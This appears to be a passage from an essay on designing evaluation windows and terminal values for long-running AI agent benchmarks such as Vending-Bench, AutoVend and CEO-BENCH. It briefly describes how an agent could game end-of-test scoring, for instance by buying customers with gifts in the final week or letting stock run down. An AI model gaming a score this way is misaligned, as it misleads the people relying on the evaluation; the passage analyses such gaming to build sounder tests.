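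Simulated business benchmarks differ in whether unsold stock counts toward the score. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) counted cash and unsold stock, valued at its wholesale price. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the money balance, according to Epoch AI. This gives an agent a reason to let its shelves empty near the end. Counting stock at wholesale price removes that reason, but it values useless stock as highly as stock that will sell tomorrow.

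AutoVend counts unexpired stock at cost, which can hide losses from overordering, as it did in one run with the model Kimi K3. Between days 136 and 169, the agent placed the same order for 21 products six times, although some of them had no sales in that period. It already had 2,158 unexpired units of one such product in the warehouse when it ordered another 80. Stock in AutoVend lasts at least 30 days after it arrives, so those 80 units still counted at the full purchase price on day 180, and the loss would have appeared only after the test ended.

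Kimi K3 had the lowest average score of the five models, so this looks like poor management rather than an attempt to game the test. Buying stock can't raise a score that values stock at cost, but it can hide a loss. An agent can game the test when something adds more to the score than it costs to buy. If each customer adds $300 to the terminal value and a $200 gift is enough to attract one, the agent can raise its score by $100 per customer in the final week, even if they all leave the week after.

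Customers are particularly hard to value. CEO-BENCH's score excludes the value of customers who remain at the end. In Chen and colleagues' results, a forecast that Claude Fable 5 wrote on day 469 of its best run suggests that those customers may not have been worth much. The forecast listed about 7,000 subscriptions, with $1.05 million in payments due over the next four weeks, but its central estimate for the following week was a gain of only about $8,500 after costs and cancellations. Adding a year of subscription payments to the score would have doubled it, even though the business was barely breaking even.

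A better terminal value would use the profit that remaining customers are likely to bring before they leave. In a simulator, the evaluator could also let a fixed program take over every agent's business at the end of the window and run it for another year. Useless stock would then expire, and customers attracted by gifts would leave. AutoVend's designers already have a suitable program, which beat four of their five agents. But a fixed program might ruin a good strategy that only the original agent could carry out.

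Any terminal value is partly a guess, so the evaluator should try several, as NICE recommends for treatments. Assuming no further effect after month 12 is cautious for the warehouse, which would go on to earn more, but generous for the shop that cut customer support, which would go on to lose customers. A cautious evaluator should therefore include a scenario in which late harm continues.

### Random closing dates

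A terminal value reduces the end-of-window effect only if it is accurate. Another remedy is to give the evaluation the same chance of ending after every month. If that chance is *p*, a result in month *n* counts only if the evaluation has survived the *n* − 1 months before it. The probability of this is δ^(*n* − 1), where δ = 1 − *p*. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the monthly results, then

expected score = *x*₁ + δ*x*₂ + δ²*x*₃ + …

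This is also the formula for discounting, in which each month counts for slightly less than the one before. An agent that maximises its average score should therefore behave as if it discounted the future at a constant rate. The expected time remaining is always 1/*p* months, so the agent never reaches a point where the end is near.

With a 2% chance of stopping each month, the evaluation lasts 50 months on average. If the warehouse keeps earning 20 a month, starting it adds about 715 to the expected score, whether the agent starts in month 1 or month 40. The agent has a reason to build as long as the monthly chance of stopping is below about 8%.

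Each month, the chance that the window closes, if it is still open, has to be the same. If the closing date is instead equally likely to be any of the first 24 months, that chance rises from 1 in 24 in the first month to certainty in the last. An agent that knows this will stop investing as month 24 approaches.

An owner may also prefer early money because of interest. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of game theory, gives a discount factor that combines the two:

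δ = (1 − *p*) / (1 + *r*)

Here *r* is the interest rate per period. With *p* at 2% and *r* at 1% a month, δ is about 0.97.

Researchers already use random endings to test AI agents in repeated games. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), each game had 200 guaranteed rounds and then a 75% chance of continuing after every round. That suits a game in which each round produces its reward immediately, but it would suit the warehouse badly because the game lasts only three more rounds on average after round 200. An agent that knew the rules would stop building shortly before the guaranteed rounds ended.

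Closing the window at random also makes individual scores noisier. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that a game with a random end and an endless discounted game have the same expected payoffs but different payoff distributions. With a 2% monthly chance of stopping, about a quarter of evaluations would close before month 15, when a warehouse started in month 1 would still be losing money. In those runs, an agent that never invested would win. The method is therefore best for training and for simulators, where an evaluator can average hundreds of runs, and does little for the owner of one real shop.

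### A window chosen because the judges agreed

Evaluators sometimes choose a window because it gives consistent scores, without checking whether it covers the consequences of the agent's decisions. *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) evaluates a system that predicts share prices and adjusts its own settings each day. Three language models judged the system's decisions in five-day blocks, including whether it recognised a change in the market and recovered from errors.

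The researchers tried windows of three, five, seven and ten days. They preferred five days partly because it matched the length of the system's own error history. Scores also varied less at five days than at three, and agreement between judges was highest, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 at three days and 0.78 at ten.

Judges can agree about a window that omits what matters, because agreement shows only that they apply a standard consistently. The longer windows scored worse because they more often mixed different market conditions, but periods of mixed conditions may be the most informative for evaluating a system meant to adapt to changing markets. The researchers also kept each block within one range of market volatility, which leaves out many of the changes the system was built to handle.

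Five days is especially short for judging recovery from errors, because an error on day 5 leaves no time to see a correction. In 82 blocks with no significant errors, all three judges agreed on a default score of 3 out of 5, although they had seen no recovery to judge.

The system's main output is a forecast for the next day, so a five-day window does cover the immediate results. The researchers also compared the judges' scores with later trading results and found a correlation of 0.72 between the overall score and the Sharpe ratio over the next 20 trading days. However, the judges gave lower scores in volatile markets, and volatility could also have lowered the Sharpe ratio, so some of this correlation may reflect the market rather than the decisions. A 20-day check also can't show how the decisions turn out over the following year.

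It would have been better to choose whichever of the four windows had scores that best predicted results over several months, checked on periods not used to design the test. Agreement between judges could then have settled a tie.

### When the model has been replaced

Even a carefully chosen two-year window may outlast the agent. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives November 30, 2026 as the retirement date for the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025, so that version lasted 14 months. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 is guaranteed only until November 9, 2027, so an evaluator who started a two-year test with it in December 2026 couldn't be sure of finishing with the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they are still studying. It has promised to preserve the models' weights, but that doesn't give evaluators access to them.

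Medical research already has this problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that 62% of randomised trials studied a discontinued family of models, compared with 25% of studies that only compared models. Randomised trials have the most trustworthy benchmarks, so the best evidence is often about models that are no longer available. The difference seems to come largely from which models researchers chose to study, so the slowness of trials may not fully explain it.

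A two-year result can still be useful after the model is no longer in use, because it remains a valid record of whether the owner was better off. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes measuring what happened from drawing conclusions about current systems, and notes that a 500-day-old study can still be authoritative about what happened. Writers often fail to separate the two. In *Frontier Lag*, Salahshoor (2026) estimated that about half of the abstracts in an audit of AI evaluations stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

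The result also shows how payoffs develop over time. If customers began to leave seven months after an agent cut support, they may well leave after a similar delay when its successor makes similar cuts, because the delay depends mostly on the customers. Evaluators can use that delay to set the next window.

The old result is much weaker evidence about the new model's judgement. An evaluator could give the new model the information its predecessor had at 100 past decisions. If it makes the same choice in 90, the old outcomes are a reasonable guide to those 90, and the new follow-up can concentrate on the other ten. This works only if the new model hasn't learned how the decisions turned out, for example from its training data. The comparison also covers only situations the old model encountered, and an agent that makes different early choices will face different situations later.

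Many owners will instead upgrade the model during the test. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty on platforms that keep improving a feature during a long experiment, so that the experiment measures the effect of a sequence of versions. If a shop uses three models for eight months each and gains $30,000 in total, the owner can't tell how much of the gain came from each model. But the total is still useful to an owner who plans to subscribe to a service and accept every upgrade. To learn about each version as well, a chain could upgrade a random half of its agent-run branches first and compare the two halves for a few months.

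### Windows for four kinds of agent

The table gives starting points, which an evaluator should change when a different window would better fit the expected payoff path. The trading agent's one-year window is a compromise, since a year is about as long as a model stays in use but too short to detect modest skill. The business operator's window comes from the illustrative formula and should always extend well past the expected break-even date.

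No single window suits a personal adviser, because advice about televisions shows results much sooner than advice about careers. The coding agent's window is as long as the follow-up in the Cursor study, because messy code can outlast an early gain in speed.

| Agent | Main window | Comparison | Value at the close | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | 12 months, mainly to detect large losses and broken rules | An index fund of equal risk and a simple trading rule | Market price of the holdings, less the cost of selling them | A new record for any agent chosen as the best of several |
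| Business operator | 18 to 24 months, or longer with randomly chosen comparison branches | Branches chosen at random to keep their managers | Likely profit from remaining customers, and stock at the price it would fetch | Monthly results, spending on long-term projects near the close, and follow-up at 36 months |
| Personal adviser | Days for a purchase, weeks for sleep, at least a year for a career | People chosen at random to receive ordinary information | A separate count of decisions whose results are still unknown | Ratings before and after the outcome, and decisions made without the adviser |
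| Coding agent | 6 months of later maintenance | Similar tasks given at random to people or another agent | The time a new programmer needs to make a standard change | Automatic tests on the first day, and faults found within 12 months |
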